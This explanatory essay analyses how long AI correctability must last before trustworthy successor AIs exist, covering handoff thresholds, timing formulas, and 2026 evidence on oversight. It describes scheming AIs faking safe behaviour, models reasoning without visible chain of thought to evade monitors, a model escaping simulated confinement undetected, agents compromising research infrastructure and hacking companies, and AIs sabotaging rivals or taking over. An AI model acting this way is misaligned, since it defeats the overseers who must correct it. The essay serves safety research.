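# How long AI correction must hold before trustworthy successors exist

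## What is the window, and why does its length matter?

AI developers can mostly still correct their systems. When a model behaves badly, its developer can stop, retrain or replace it, and the model lets this happen. Correction here means that ability, which includes the system's willingness to go along with it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing great harm, often call this willingness corrigibility. Many of them doubt that people could keep correcting AI systems far more capable than any human, and some have settled for the more modest goal of keeping AI correctable only until there are systems that people can trust to build and oversee later ones. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) treats corrigibility as a way to gain time while the danger from AI is most acute, and leaves open whether it makes sense in the long run.

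Laid out as an argument, the strategy runs:

1. People cannot directly control AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. People can keep somewhat weaker AI correctable for a time.
3. That weaker AI can help to make trustworthy successors, meaning AIs that people can rely on, without effective human checking, to make the next systems safe and to keep them so.
4. So correction has to last only until trustworthy successors exist.

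OpenAI stated the opening premise flatly in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), writing that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Redwood Research studies how to get safe work out of AIs that may be hostile. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* adds a competitive reason. As AIs take over more decisions, a developer that insists on making every decision itself falls behind.

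Scheming is an obstacle to keeping weaker AI correctable. A scheming AI deliberately pretends to behave well in order to pursue aims its developers do not share. It would accept correction for as long as refusing would expose it, so its record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it will do once it can refuse safely.

Even an honest AI might not help much with making a successor trustworthy, because the work is open-ended and conceptually confusing, and people cannot easily check the results. Redwood Research therefore asks that the AIs not scheme and that they also have good judgement where feedback is poor or absent.

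The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that each generation of trusted AIs makes the next one at least as trustworthy. If that is false, people will need to be able to correct every new generation, and the window will never end. Redwood Research wants AIs to stay corrigible to some human group or institution even after the successors exist, but people would no longer rely on catching the mistakes themselves.

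### Where the idea comes from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the unstated assumption in *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses the word broadly, for an AI that helps its makers find out whether they built the right thing, keeps them informed, leaves them in effective control of their resources, and ensures that later AIs do the same. He argues that an AI with a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's preferences would ordinarily build successors with the same distortion or a worse one. A corrigible AI would try to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, because even a rough model of those preferences is enough to predict that the overseer wants the model improved. Small errors should then shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a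 balance beam as others picture it.

He grants that the argument is informal and that corrigibility learned in training can still break down in unfamiliar conditions. A later essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, disputes the idea of a basin itself. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to get into. It also thinks the basin must include competence and wisdom as well as corrigibility.

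In July 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a plan with a four-year deadline, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The company would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", alignment being the work of making AI systems follow human intentions, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. So that it could trust the first such researcher, OpenAI planned to use AIs to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

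The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that it never received close to the pledged share and that executives routinely refused its requests for more chips. Both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024. OpenAI said the work would continue inside its other research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). These events don't test the premises, because nobody ran the plan at the scale its designers had asked for, but they do suggest that any estimate of how long the work takes should allow for developers giving it fewer resources than they promised.

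In 2025 Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, argued that human researchers should make it their goal to hand their jobs to AIs safely, instead of aiming directly at safe superintelligence, because a weaker system is easier to evaluate than a superintelligent one. He wrote that the AIs should be more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable at everything the job requires. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than capability.

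OpenAI has since returned to the automated researcher. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has a "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and aims for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline for solving the whole alignment problem. OpenAI notes that such a system could do alignment research too, but states that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design and build their own successors with little human help.

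### Three periods in the life of one developer

A hypothetical company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its AIs write code, run experiments and speed up its safety research. The company confines them, logs what they do and uses other programs to monitor the logs. If one of these AIs were secretly working against the company, the safeguards would still catch it before it caused a disaster. This is called direct control. The preparation period is the time during which AIs already speed up safety research and direct control still works.

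OpenAI in 2026 is probably the best-documented real case of something like this window. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work, yet OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. People also still set the research priorities. The company was able to make corrections that summer, though after the damage was done. In July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It is less clear how well the safeguards would work against a model trying hard to beat them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on reading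 a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour: "Our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing."

The window is the time from the loss of direct control to the existence of trustworthy successors. The invented company enters it when it finishes training a model that could get past every safeguard if the model tried. The company may notice no difference that day. The staff can still press the stop button, and it still works, but only because the model lets it. Correction now depends on the model's willingness to accept it, not on the company's safeguards. The company's task is to use this model, while it remains willing, to produce one that deserves trust.

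A developer might skip the window altogether, if AIs became good enough to take over the work before they became too capable to control.

Once a trustworthy successor exists, the company can make the handoff, which means letting AIs do nearly all the safety research, strategy and building of successors without effective human checking. After the window, the AIs still face outside risk, which is danger from sources other than the company's own AIs, such as a rival's unsafe system. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan for a cautious company in the lead, in which the AIs either outpace the competitors or find some way to stall them.

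A company can also make the handoff without deciding to. The roadmap's planners expect that, in practice, companies will push capability up too fast, put off a deliberate handoff because they want to keep people involved, and end up handing off anyway once people are too slow to follow what is going on. Clymer imagines AIs that complete ten thousand four-hour research tasks every day while a researcher clicks "approve" on what they deploy. The researcher is nominally in charge, but nobody would know if the AIs were faking their safety results. Unless those AIs happen to be trustworthy, the company is still inside the window and can no longer correct them.

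### How long is long enough?

Suppose the company has a training method that keeps its models willing to accept correction for two months after the company loses direct control. Whether two months is enough depends on how long it takes to make a trustworthy successor. The method suffices if that work takes six weeks, but if it takes a year, the method fails ten months before the successor is ready.

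Rivals impose a second limit. Lead time is how long a developer can delay before a less careful rival catches up, and the roadmap assumes somewhere between one and twelve months of it. The company cannot spend all of that inside the window, because the AIs need some of it afterwards. Write *w* for the length of the window, *h* for how long correction holds once direct control has gone, *L* for the lead time left at that moment, and *r* for the part of the lead that the AIs need after the handoff. In this simple picture the strategy requires

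*w* ≤ *h* and *w* + *r* ≤ *L*.

If the company has a six-month lead and keeps one month in reserve, it has five months to use, so a window of five and a half months is too long even if correction would have held indefinitely. The company can sometimes extend its lead, *L*, for instance by persuading governments to slow its rivals, and AIs may be able to help with that.

Real correction methods don't fail on a fixed date, so it may be more natural to think of a risk of failure that grows with the length of the window. If, for illustration, correction had a 5% chance of failing each month, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting through a two-month window, 54% through a one-year window, and 16% through a three-year window.

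The calculation assumes that risk builds up over time, but correction may be most likely to fail when a developer trains a more capable model. The 5% risk would then apply to each generation of models, and ten generations would carry about a 40% chance of failure whether the company trained them in two months or three years. In that case, a shorter window would be no safer in itself, and it would give the company less time to prepare for each generation.

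### Kinds of takeoff

How quickly one generation of AI follows another depends on takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In a sudden takeoff, AI makes this transition very quickly, with little or nothing in between. A slow takeoff lasts years, typically because progress has to wait for chips, power stations and factories. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

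In a "software-only takeoff", AI progress comes from AIs improving AI software, including algorithms and training methods, with little or no growth in computing hardware. This could be fast because nobody has to build new hardware. Redwood Research considers it the most likely source of very rapid progress around the level of ability at which handoff becomes possible. It doesn't require a single leap, since a company's AIs might make a hundred small improvements in a few months.

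How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from whether ability rises smoothly or in jumps. Writers have long said "slow" when they meant "smooth", as the blogger Raemon complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, but a smooth takeoff could easily take less calendar time than one with jumps. If AI improves steadily, developers use each version to help build the next, so progress starts to compound early, whereas if the important advance comes late and all at once, AI contributes little to AI research before then.

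For the invented company, duration determines how many weeks its staff and its AIs have for safety research, and continuity determines how much the tests on this month's model reveal about next month's. Ten small steps in ten weeks leave little time, but each new model closely resembles one that the company has already examined. If two years of little change end in a single leap, the company has plenty of time but spends most of it studying systems unlike the one the leap produces.

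### Two meanings of "short"

People say that the window is short as good news and as bad news, sometimes about the same few months.

Correction does not have to hold for long, because the AIs that take over need not be vastly superhuman. In an essay, Redwood Research says it would hand off to systems whose quality of thought is no better than that of the best human experts, though it expects them to work perhaps thirty times as fast. The first ones need not be perfectly aligned, since they would keep improving their own alignment. Redwood tentatively puts the chance that well-prepared AIs would manage the remaining risks above 90%, given only about a month of lead time. That month comes after the handoff, so it is not an estimate of the window's length, and the 90% figure assumes that the handoff went well.

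A short window can be bad news because it leaves people very little time to notice a fault and repair it. The roadmap is written for a careful company with up to a year's lead, and its planners still think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

The optimist is talking about how long the work takes, and the pessimist about how long events allow for it. If the invented company has six months and needs only six weeks to make a trustworthy successor, its window is short in the welcome sense. If it needs a year, the pessimist will call the window short too, but the window will still be open when the six months run out.

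## When does the window open, and when does it close?

Measuring *w*, the length of the window, requires dating both the loss of direct control and the arrival of the first trustworthy successor. Writers on the subject use at least three markers for the opening alone, and those markers could fall months apart at a single company.

### Markers for the opening

Clymer considers people to have in effect handed over to AIs once AIs do most of a company's internal research on AI software and human oversight has little bearing on whether the situation is safe. In his example, AIs complete ten thousand four-hour tasks a day, which is as much work as 5,000 people would do in eight hours each. Spending even ten minutes checking each task would require about 210 reviewers every day, and ten minutes is not long to find a deliberate flaw in four hours of research. A company could therefore reach this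 point through the volume of work alone, with AIs no smarter than the people they replace.

The alignment roadmap accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group uses a marker it calls "trust handoff", the point at which a set of AIs is capable enough, and people have given it enough power, that it could take over if it tried. In an everyday version, a programmer who lets an AI write most of a program relies on it not to plant a security hole, because the programmer could easily miss one. In the large version, many thousands of copies of one AI run across a company's data centres, help secure their own network, advise the leadership, and have just been given the job of designing their successor. They seem loyal, but the company could not stop them if they weren't.

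The roadmap's planners instead use the maximum controllable capability, the highest level of ability at which control techniques remain effective. A model can exceed this level because it is too capable for any safeguard the company has, or because the safeguards that would work cost too much for the work the company gets in return. The level therefore depends partly on what a company is willing to pay.

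Suppose the invented company finishes training a new model in March. Strict isolation would contain the model but allow it to do almost no useful work, and the company's ordinary safeguards would not contain it. In May the company gives the model ordinary access to the research systems. By August the model does most of the research, and nobody can follow that research. The company passed the maximum controllable capability in March, handed off trust in May and met Clymer's test in August. The window opened in May, because until then isolation would have prevented a disaster, and afterwards only the model's willingness to avoid one does. If isolation would have failed too, the window opened in March.

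The markers can also come in a different order. A company might automate most of its research with models too weak to take over, and stop checking what they do. Its oversight would then do little for safety. But because the company could regain direct control by checking again, it would still be in the preparation period, though using it badly.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

The AI Futures Project distinguishes trust handoff from "decision handoff", in which AIs make the decisions, either officially or because the person in charge approves whatever they propose. In one of its scenarios, a committee oversees an army of superintelligences that has negotiated a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee doesn't object, because every time it objected in the past, the AIs patiently explained why it was wrong, and it agreed and gave its approval after only losing time.

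A company can hand off either trust or decisions without handing off the other. In May, the invented company has handed off trust but kept every decision for itself. The forecasters expect most powerful actors to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. There may then be an awkward period in which AIs can seize power while people slow them down on problems they could have solved. The forecasters are not confident that handing off decisions late would be a mistake, because trustworthy AIs might still make decisions that people regret. They compare the AIs to a candidate for chief executive of a charity who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but whose attitude to risk would lead the charity in a direction the board does not want.

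The trust handoff determines when the window opens. Keeping decisions in human hands does not shorten the window, because a human signature on every decision does not restore the ability to stop a model that resists. The handoff described in the previous section is mostly a handoff of decisions, which should happen after the window has closed. The two handoffs are easy to confuse. Someone who hears that a plan hands off to AIs very early may reply that people will still be making all the important decisions, but that can be true even after the window has opened.

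The usual reason to hand off trust to AIs that have not earned it is that the alternatives look worse, for instance because two countries are racing towards superintelligence and are close to war. Some researchers think it could be right to give up control even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming. If so, when the window opens would depend partly on a decision a company makes under pressure, and rivals could make it open sooner even if the company's models stayed the same.

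### Are the markers too vague to date?

One critic of these terms points out that something like trust handoff has already happened between people. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its shareholders spend little time watching them, yet few would say the shareholders have handed off trust to the staff. The critic argues that unless someone says where the line is, a forecast of trust handoff in a particular year can never be wrong. It also seems unlikely that anyone will ever make a choice that feels like handing off trust. The critic would rather ask how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and whether power sits with one AI or with many different ones.

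The forecasters conceded some of this. They thought the comparison with a workforce was good and invited other terms, but they held that the concepts can be tested, even though they would like them to be easier to measure. Clymer does not believe in a single moment either, and expects the role of human researchers to shrink continuously. Redwood Research describes a spectrum from AIs that people treat as hostile to AIs that people trust with everything. A company might rely on AIs for one kind of work while still checking their work on another, and Redwood expects such partial reliance to matter well before full reliance does.

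The critic seems right that nobody will be able to name the exact day. The maximum controllable capability is easier to pin down than the other markers, though, because a company can test for it. In a control evaluation, one team plays a hostile AI and tries to sabotage some work, while the company checks whether its safeguards catch the sabotage. The threshold lies between the last model whose sabotage was caught and the first whose sabotage was missed. If the company releases a new model internally every two months, the test can date the opening to within about two months, provided the team draws out the model's full ability. An error of that size hardly matters if the window lasts three years, but if it lasts ten weeks, the company might not learn that it has opened until it is nearly over.

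### What would close it?

Clymer wants the AIs to surpass the people they replace in both capability and trustworthiness. To check capability, staff would work with the AIs for several months and try hard to catch their mistakes. The company could also remove a year of safety research from the training data and see whether the AIs rediscover it. Capability is easier to check than trustworthiness because it concerns only the AIs' observable behavior.

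Under the trust condition, the AIs have to be about as safe as they appear, and to stay so until the task is finished. He offers four kinds of argument that a company could combine:

- The AIs are roughly aligned, are not faking it, and will keep checking one another for drift.
- Even if they are not aligned, automated safeguards force many of them to misbehave at nearly the same time before any harm gets through.
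- AIs under human supervision have already done so much research on whether to hand over that more of it would hardly change the answer.
- The AIs have incentives to behave well, much as employees do.

The first of these matters most. Clymer thinks that automated safeguards would eventually break as the AIs improved, and he would much rather rely on alignment, with the safeguards as a second layer. He compares alignment to a ball resting in a bowl. Each new generation of AI nudges the ball, but it rolls back to the centre if the nudges are small and the AIs have time to repair the damage between them. He does not know whether the comparison holds, but he says AIs could investigate this as well as people could.

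That answer depends on the fact that his conditions require AIs to be safer than human oversight, but not necessarily safe. A company whose oversight has become almost worthless could meet them with AIs that have a substantial chance of causing a disaster, because keeping people in charge would be worse. The handoff might then be the right choice, but the company would not have a trustworthy successor in the sense used here. The window would still be open, and nobody would be left who could correct the AIs.

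Redwood Research's proposed standard comes closer to marking when the window actually closes. An AI is in what Redwood calls the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs it builds are more so. It also must not cause a catastrophe along the way, either by taking over or by building something that does. The first such AIs would need to match the best human experts throughout work that would take people decades, though they could start with a few years' worth and use it to make themselves reliable for longer. Redwood guesses that most of the difficulty lies in getting AIs to safely match top experts for even a month, and that going from a month to a decade is easier.

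Such a basin may not exist, though Redwood thinks it more likely that one exists but is very hard to reach. Without one, people could still hand AIs many tasks, but not the task of making the next AIs trustworthy. No system would count as a trustworthy successor, so the window would have no natural end. People would need another way out, such as a pause of several decades in which human researchers did the work.

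AIs that reach the basin also have to stay in it as they improve, and Redwood calls the extra effort this takes a tax. For AI progress on a fixed amount of hardware, the tax is the research needed to keep a given level of ability in the basin, divided by the research needed to reach that level. It might be negligible or ten to one. At ten to one, a careful developer would have one eleventh of its research effort left for making AI more capable, and a rival with equal resources that ignored the problem could advance about eleven times as fast. The reserve *r* in the previous section covers this extra research. Redwood thinks the tax should eventually become small, because abundant AI labour probably helps safety research more than capability research.

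A trustworthy successor could exist for some time before anyone knew it was trustworthy. Redwood expects a company in a hurry to hand off when its best guess is that doing so beats the alternatives, without being confident that it has hit any particular target. As time runs out, that point might come while the risk is still extreme. So the window can close in three senses: when a trustworthy successor exists, when the company has good evidence that it does, and when the company hands off.

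After the handoff, the AIs still have to deal with rivals. The roadmap's planners sketch four ways in which this could end:

1. The AIs find a way of aligning much more capable systems that is cheap enough for competitors to adopt, and they share it. Many aligned AIs then exist side by side.
2. They outrun every competitor.
3. They get governments to stop competitors, either by barring them from building such systems or by making everyone use the safe methods even where they are expensive.
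4. They stop competitors by sabotage, which in its most extreme form means that the leading company takes over the world.

The window closes when the successor exists, not at any of these end states. Correction, meaning people overruling an AI that resists, therefore doesn't have to last until the rivals are dealt with. But the end states do affect how good the successor has to be. An AI that might have to sabotage foreign laboratories for its developer needs better judgement than one that only has to publish a method, and a mistake about its trustworthiness would do far more harm.

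### A gap between two thresholds

The roadmap pairs the maximum controllable capability with the minimum handoff capability, the lowest level of ability at which a handoff could succeed if the AI were also aligned. An AI at that level can at least automate both AI research and the continuing work of keeping AI safe, perhaps after some narrow improvements. It is not necessarily trustworthy, because a schemer could also be at this level or well above it.

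If the minimum handoff capability is the lower of the two, the invented company's AIs become good enough to take over the work while its safeguards would still catch them if they turned against it. The company can stop there, use its lead to test and repair them, and hand off when it is satisfied. Direct control would last until the successor was ready, so the window would never open. The company could still lose this advantage if it kept scaling while it put off the decision.

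If the minimum handoff capability is the higher of the two, the core of the window is the period when the company's AIs are too capable to control but not yet capable enough for a handoff. During this period, the company cannot rely on its safeguards or its AIs' judgement, only on the AIs' willingness to accept correction.

The roadmap's default is to keep scaling to the minimum handoff capability and to pause there for most of the lead. More capable AIs do more safety work, so a month of pause is worth more later than earlier. The planners recommend this even where it means losing some control on the way, because they assume a lead of at most a year and think the extra time at that level is worth the risk. A company with a large lead could stop earlier and still have enough time. So could a company whose secrets leak so badly that its rivals advance mainly by copying it, since stopping would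 slow them down too.

A company could also choose not to go through this period, letting its rivals overtake it and spending everything it has on safety research that it gives away. The planners suspect this might look obviously right in hindsight, but they think chief executives would rule it out. Another option is to use controllable AI to develop whole brain emulation, which means running a human mind on a computer, so that people could keep up with AI without having to trust it. By one very tentative estimate, this would take an enormous effort and come three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives, so a twelve-month lead would not be nearly enough.

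Nobody knows which threshold is lower, and the answer may depend on learning ability. Safety research often involves drawing conclusions from very little evidence, and Redwood Research considers whether AIs would have to learn from small amounts of data as well as top human experts do. An AI that could would have far more data to learn from than a person meets in a lifetime, and it might become vastly superhuman in less than a month. The minimum handoff capability would then be far above anything people could control. Redwood tentatively thinks that AIs can make up for slower learning with more data and their other advantages, but says this is unclear.

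Developers can move both thresholds. Cheaper and better safeguards raise the maximum controllable capability. Training that improves AIs at conceptual research and strategic judgement, without improving them at everything else, lowers the minimum handoff capability. Ordinary commercial progress could widen the gap if AIs became excellent at writing code and running experiments, where success is easy to check, but lagged in the open-ended work that a handoff requires. By the time they were ready for the handoff, they might already be speeding up AI research enormously.

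### From the gap to a number of months

A rough formula connects the gap to the calendar. Let *g* be the distance from the maximum controllable capability up to the minimum handoff capability, in years of AI progress at recent rates. Let *s* be the speed of progress during the crossing, relative to those rates, and *v* the time that the company spends paused for checking after it has lost direct control. Then

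length = *g*/*s* + *v*.

With *g* = 1, *s* = 1 and *v* = 0, the window lasts 12 months. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody has measured *g*.

There is now a published estimate of *s* for one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a November assessment of Anthropic by the research group METR. It put the pace of progress in AI capabilities at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. If *g* is one year of progress at the 2024–25 pace, the formula gives these lengths:

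| Speed *s* | No pause | Three-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 1.3 | 9.2 months | 12.2 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 7 months |

Faster progress shortens only the first term. A three-month pause makes up a fifth of the window at the old pace and more than two fifths at triple that pace. The invented company has a six-month lead and keeps one month in reserve, which leaves it five months to use. At double speed it needs six months to cross the gap, so it runs out of time before it can check anything. At triple speed it crosses in four months and has one month for checking, provided faster progress has not also shortened its lead.

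The formula is a simplification. If progress speeds up during the crossing, *s* has to be the average over the whole crossing. If the thresholds come in the reverse order, *g* is negative and the formula doesn't apply. Reaching the minimum handoff capability does not by itself produce an aligned AI, so *v* has to include any alignment work left unfinished at that point. A pause before direct control is lost extends the preparation period and doesn't count towards *v*. Adding time there is less risky than adding it later if correction becomes less reliable as the window goes on.

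The estimate of *s* is shaky. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

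Another measure, the share of research that AI does, bears on Clymer's marker. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If leading a piece of work is roughly what Clymer means by doing it, Anthropic was about halfway to meeting his first condition. OpenAI measured how coding agents speed up its own research and described their performance as still uneven. A company whose tools are improving at this rate can go from a quarter to a half quickly. Clymer's second condition, that human oversight has little bearing on safety, depends on how well people can still see what the AIs are doing.

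### How much direct control is left?

At the end of 2026, the evidence on oversight concerns two different problems. Companies do not use all the oversight they could, and the best available oversight is getting weaker.

The first problem showed up at OpenAI, where one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents for signs of misalignment from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two had access to the company's internal code and the monitors' configuration, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert it. They found several weaknesses. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in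 OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), they also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

OpenAI has since said that it fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, though METR has not evaluated that claim. The test covered the system as it stood on 21 July and did not account for changes already under way. A week after METR published its findings, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by AI reviewers, AI investigators and human responders. Gaps of this kind are mostly engineering problems, and closing them brings a company nearer to the control its methods allow. But they suggest that a company's actual control can fall well short of its maximum controllable capability,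 so its window could open earlier than the threshold implies.

The second problem is harder to fix. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading AI models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one model monitor another's actions and written reasoning. In May, AISI warned that the foundations of this kind of oversight were likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

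One of those properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at keeping specific things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over very long texts.

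AISI also had models try to escape simulated confinement while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest version, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made a real attempt, it escaped without setting off an alarm at more than three times the rate of any earlier model. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI concluded that monitoring is still useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

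Research at OpenAI helps to explain the trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examines how each stage of a model's development affects what its written reasoning reveals. Better initial training on text, and some changes in a model's design, make it better at reasoning without writing anything down. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text produced by other models, can make it better at controlling what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. But if the finding is right, the same training that makes models more capable also makes them harder to monitor. Unless developers find a replacement for written reasoning, the maximum controllable capability would then fall as models approach it, and the window would open sooner than a forecast of capabilities alone would suggest.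 The gap *g* would also widen.

So far, the models have not made much use of these abilities. Rein (2026) judges in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AIs are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In several recent incidents, AIs pursued goals their supervisors would have rejected, even hacking other companies, but left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in the logs. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. That delay did little harm with an agent that was not trying to hide or resist, but it might be too long with a more capable model that was trying to do both.

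## How much work must be done in the window, and how fast could AIs do it?

One way to estimate *v*, the pause in the formula for the window's length, is to divide the work that remains by the speed of whoever does it. If the work would take human researchers *W* years, and AIs do it *k* times as fast, then

*v* = *W*/*k*.

Clymer supposes that AIs have only six months to make superintelligence safe and run at more than ten times human speed. At ten times human speed, six months is equivalent to five years of human research. He calls this calculation naive, but uses it to answer people who think humans should do most of the work in advance because the AIs will have no time for it. He adds that the AIs would have access to the actual systems, unlike people preparing years ahead.

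Clymer's six months begin after people hand over to AIs, so they fall outside the window if those AIs deserve trust. But the same arithmetic applies inside the window. If the invented company pauses for three months and its AIs work at ten times human speed, it gets the equivalent of two and a half years of human research. Nobody has measured *W*, so nobody knows whether that is enough. It is also unclear whether the AIs would be ten times faster at the kind of work the company needs most.

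### The tax on staying trustworthy

The AIs must do some of the work after the handoff. Redwood Research calls this work, described earlier, the "deference-goodness tax" and expresses it as a share of the effort that goes into making successors more capable.

A simple race shows how the tax turns into lead time. Suppose that the leading company would need *C* months, spending everything on capability, to reach a level at which its AIs could easily protect it from outside risk. With a tax of *t*, it needs (1 + *t*)*C* months. A rival that is *L* months behind, moves at the same speed and pays no tax needs *L* + *C*. The leader gets there first only if

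*L* > *tC*.

If *C* is six months, a 50% tax requires three months of lead, and a 1,000% tax requires five years. The required lead largely determines the reserve *r*.

The tax could be negligible if researchers had already found methods that keep working as AIs improve. It could be far above 100% if trustworthiness is harder to advance than capability, or if the first AIs have poor judgement about which safety research to do. The tax would also be higher if a company needed clumsy safeguards, such as having many AIs check each piece of work because it doesn't trust any one of them to do it well. Since trustworthiness is hard to measure, people and AIs could also put a lot of effort into the wrong things. A company can always reduce the tax by accepting more risk.

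The AIs don't need all of this time at the start. They might gain more along the way through treaties, sabotage or shared safety methods, but it has to come before they need it. For example, AIs with a four-week lead might face three steps in capability that require three, five and four weeks of safety work. After the first step they would have one week left, so they would have to gain at least four more to finish the second. A treaty that added six months would come too late if only the AIs at the third step were good enough to negotiate it.

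Redwood puts the chance of success above 90% with about a month of lead time and a good initial handoff, but this is a guess rather than a calculation. Redwood thinks more lead time could make up for some faults in the handoff, for instance if people told the AIs to be very cautious about building anything more capable. It would not make up for scheming or sufficiently bad judgement.

Redwood expects the larger delay to come before the handoff, while people work out how to make it safe. It thinks this will take at least a few months, because people have to understand and verify things. It also sees little point in waiting for an AI that works 500 times as fast as people when one that works 20 times as fast would do. If one year of human work remains after the handoff, the slower AI needs 18 days and the faster one less than a day, a small difference compared with months of preparation. But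 if 25 years of work remain, the slower AI needs 15 months and the faster one 18 days. Redwood's conclusion therefore depends on the remaining work being fairly small, or on the slower AI finding a safe way to build a faster one before it has done most of the work itself.

The preparation is also hard to rush. It includes testing whether AIs behave well on tasks that people cannot check, which takes good taste and a lot of human labour. Redwood expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months for it, and much easier with a few years. Any of this work left until the company has lost direct control counts toward *v*.

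### A century of research in three months

One reconstruction of Redwood's reasoning describes a much larger workload. In its scenario, a rival is three months away from a software-only takeoff, and a careful company has to respond by safely building extremely powerful AIs. That might require breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agency and philosophy. The reconstruction puts this work at 25 to 125 years of progress, so the AIs would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people to finish in three months.

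It then multiplies three advantages. AIs would think 50 times as fast as people. Going from 1,000 human researchers to 100,000 AIs would give another factor of 10 to 20, and working day and night would give a factor of 3. The product is between 1,500 and 3,000, which is more than the example requires, even without any gains from better coordination.

The figure for thinking speed is close to Redwood's range of 30 to 50. The speed figure applies only to research that consists of thinking. A company with a fixed number of chips also has to choose between running its AIs faster and running more of them, so it might not get the full benefit of both.

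The factor for copies already assumes that a hundredfold increase in researchers yields only a 10- to 20-fold increase in progress. Even that might be too high, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set teams of nine Claude agents to work on a single safety problem. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few and made slower progress than a team whose members each started in a different direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, saw similar convergence. On sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, 98% of the methods their agents proposed used the same basic technique. This did not visibly hurt the results there, so it isn't clear how much to reduce the factor. If progress grew only with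 the fourth root of the number of researchers, the hundredfold increase would speed up progress by a factor of about 3.

A factor of 3 for hours worked is about right if an AI works all 168 hours of the week and a person works 55. But if the 50-fold thinking speed already compares how much each gets done in a day, multiplying by 3 counts the AI's extra hours twice.

A cautious estimate might use multipliers of 30 for speed and 3.2 for copies and leave out the one for hours, which gives about 95. The AIs would then need a little over three months for 25 years of work and about 16 months for 125 years. So the lower end of the workload almost fits in the window even with every multiplier reduced. The more serious problem is that the calculation applies the multipliers to all of the work.

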